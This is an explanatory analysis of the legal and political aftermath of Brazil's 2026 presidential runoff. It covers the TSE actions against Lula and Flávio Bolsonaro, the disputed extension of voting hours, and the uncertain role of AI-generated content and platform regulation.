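After the vote, news outlets published very different totals for the actions against Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro at the TSE. Fontes (2026), in *Lula e Flávio enfrentam 22 ações no TSE após eleição*, counted 22 on 27 October. Two days later, O Dia's *TSE ainda irá julgar 29 ações eleitorais de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) gave 29, with 15 against Lula and 14 against Flávio, most of them brought by the rival campaign. VEJA's *O ‘terceiro turno’ entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no TSE* (2026) gave 18 the next day. The outlets must have used different definitions, since the court can't have tried 11 such cases overnight. One may have counted every action filed and another only those the court had admitted. The number changed again because on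 6 November the TSE allowed new actions against both campaigns to go ahead, according to VEJA's *O que significam as decisões do TSE sobre investigações* (2026).

Correio do Povo reports that the 29 actions concern abuse of power and misuse of the media. In March, the TSE classified unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media, so AI could feature in some of these cases. But the category long predates generative AI and also covers conventional broadcasting and publishing. No presidential abuse-of-power action is publicly known to rest mainly on AI content.

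Lawyers close to the campaigns expect judgments closer to the 2030 election, because gathering evidence for these actions takes a long time. That is possible, since the court was slow to decide the actions over the 2018 race, but it can move quickly when it gives a case priority. In June 2023, eight months after Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, the TSE barred him from office for eight years.

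The delay weakens the threat of a judgment more for the winner than for the loser. A judgment in 2030 would have little effect on Lula, who would have served most of the term by then and could not run for a third consecutive one. Flávio has no presidential mandate to lose, but he could want to run again, and eight years of ineligibility counted from the 2026 election would cover the next presidential race even if the court ruled shortly before it.

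### The disputed result

Flávio Bolsonaro said on election night that it was "impossible" to recognise the result, Xinhua reported, and called for the election to be annulled. Disorder at some polling places followed the last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours, according to PBS News. Lula's campaign had first asked the TSE for the extension, and turned to Justice Zanin of the Supreme Court when the TSE was slow to respond. The extension, which Nunes Marques later validated, was the first since Brazil adopted electronic voting machines.

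Flávio's supporters could object to the extension because a single judge changed the voting hours at one candidate's request while people were still voting. But the extension cannot explain the result. Even if all of the roughly 34,000 late voters had chosen Lula, they would account for only about 1% of his margin of around four million votes.

The Federal Police recorded 86 cases of possible election crimes in the runoff and opened 13 inquiries, according to Brasil de Fato's *PF registrou 86 casos de possíveis crimes eleitorais no 2º turno* (2026). These totals cover election crimes in general, so they are not evidence of AI fraud. A recorded case is also only the start of an investigation.

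In his victory speech, Lula said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms, that it needed stronger digital regulation, and that it was nobody's backyard. He may have meant Meta, given his campaign's main complaint in the runoff. If so, the alleged interference was an American company deciding whose posts people saw, not a foreign government making deepfakes, and a rule on labels or synthetic voices would do little about it.

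There is no documented link between AI content and the disorder at polling places, and the change of hours is a simpler explanation. The effect of AI content on the result is harder to assess and cannot be determined from Lupa's counts. Lula was the most frequent subject of the AI items and won, but he might have won by more without the attacks, or the jokes and attacks may have made no difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the content, and account for platforms' tendency to show political posts to people who already agree with them.

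Congress would have to pass any general law on AI or platforms, and it postponed its vote on the AI bill until after the elections. Lula promised to work with the newly elected conservative Congress, but his account of foreign interference may make agreement harder, because his opponents could see regulation as a response to his quarrel with Meta. The TSE can change its own rules without a new law. It must issue its instructions for the 2028 municipal elections by 5 March 2028, and several of the justices who decided the 2026 AI cases will probably have left by then.
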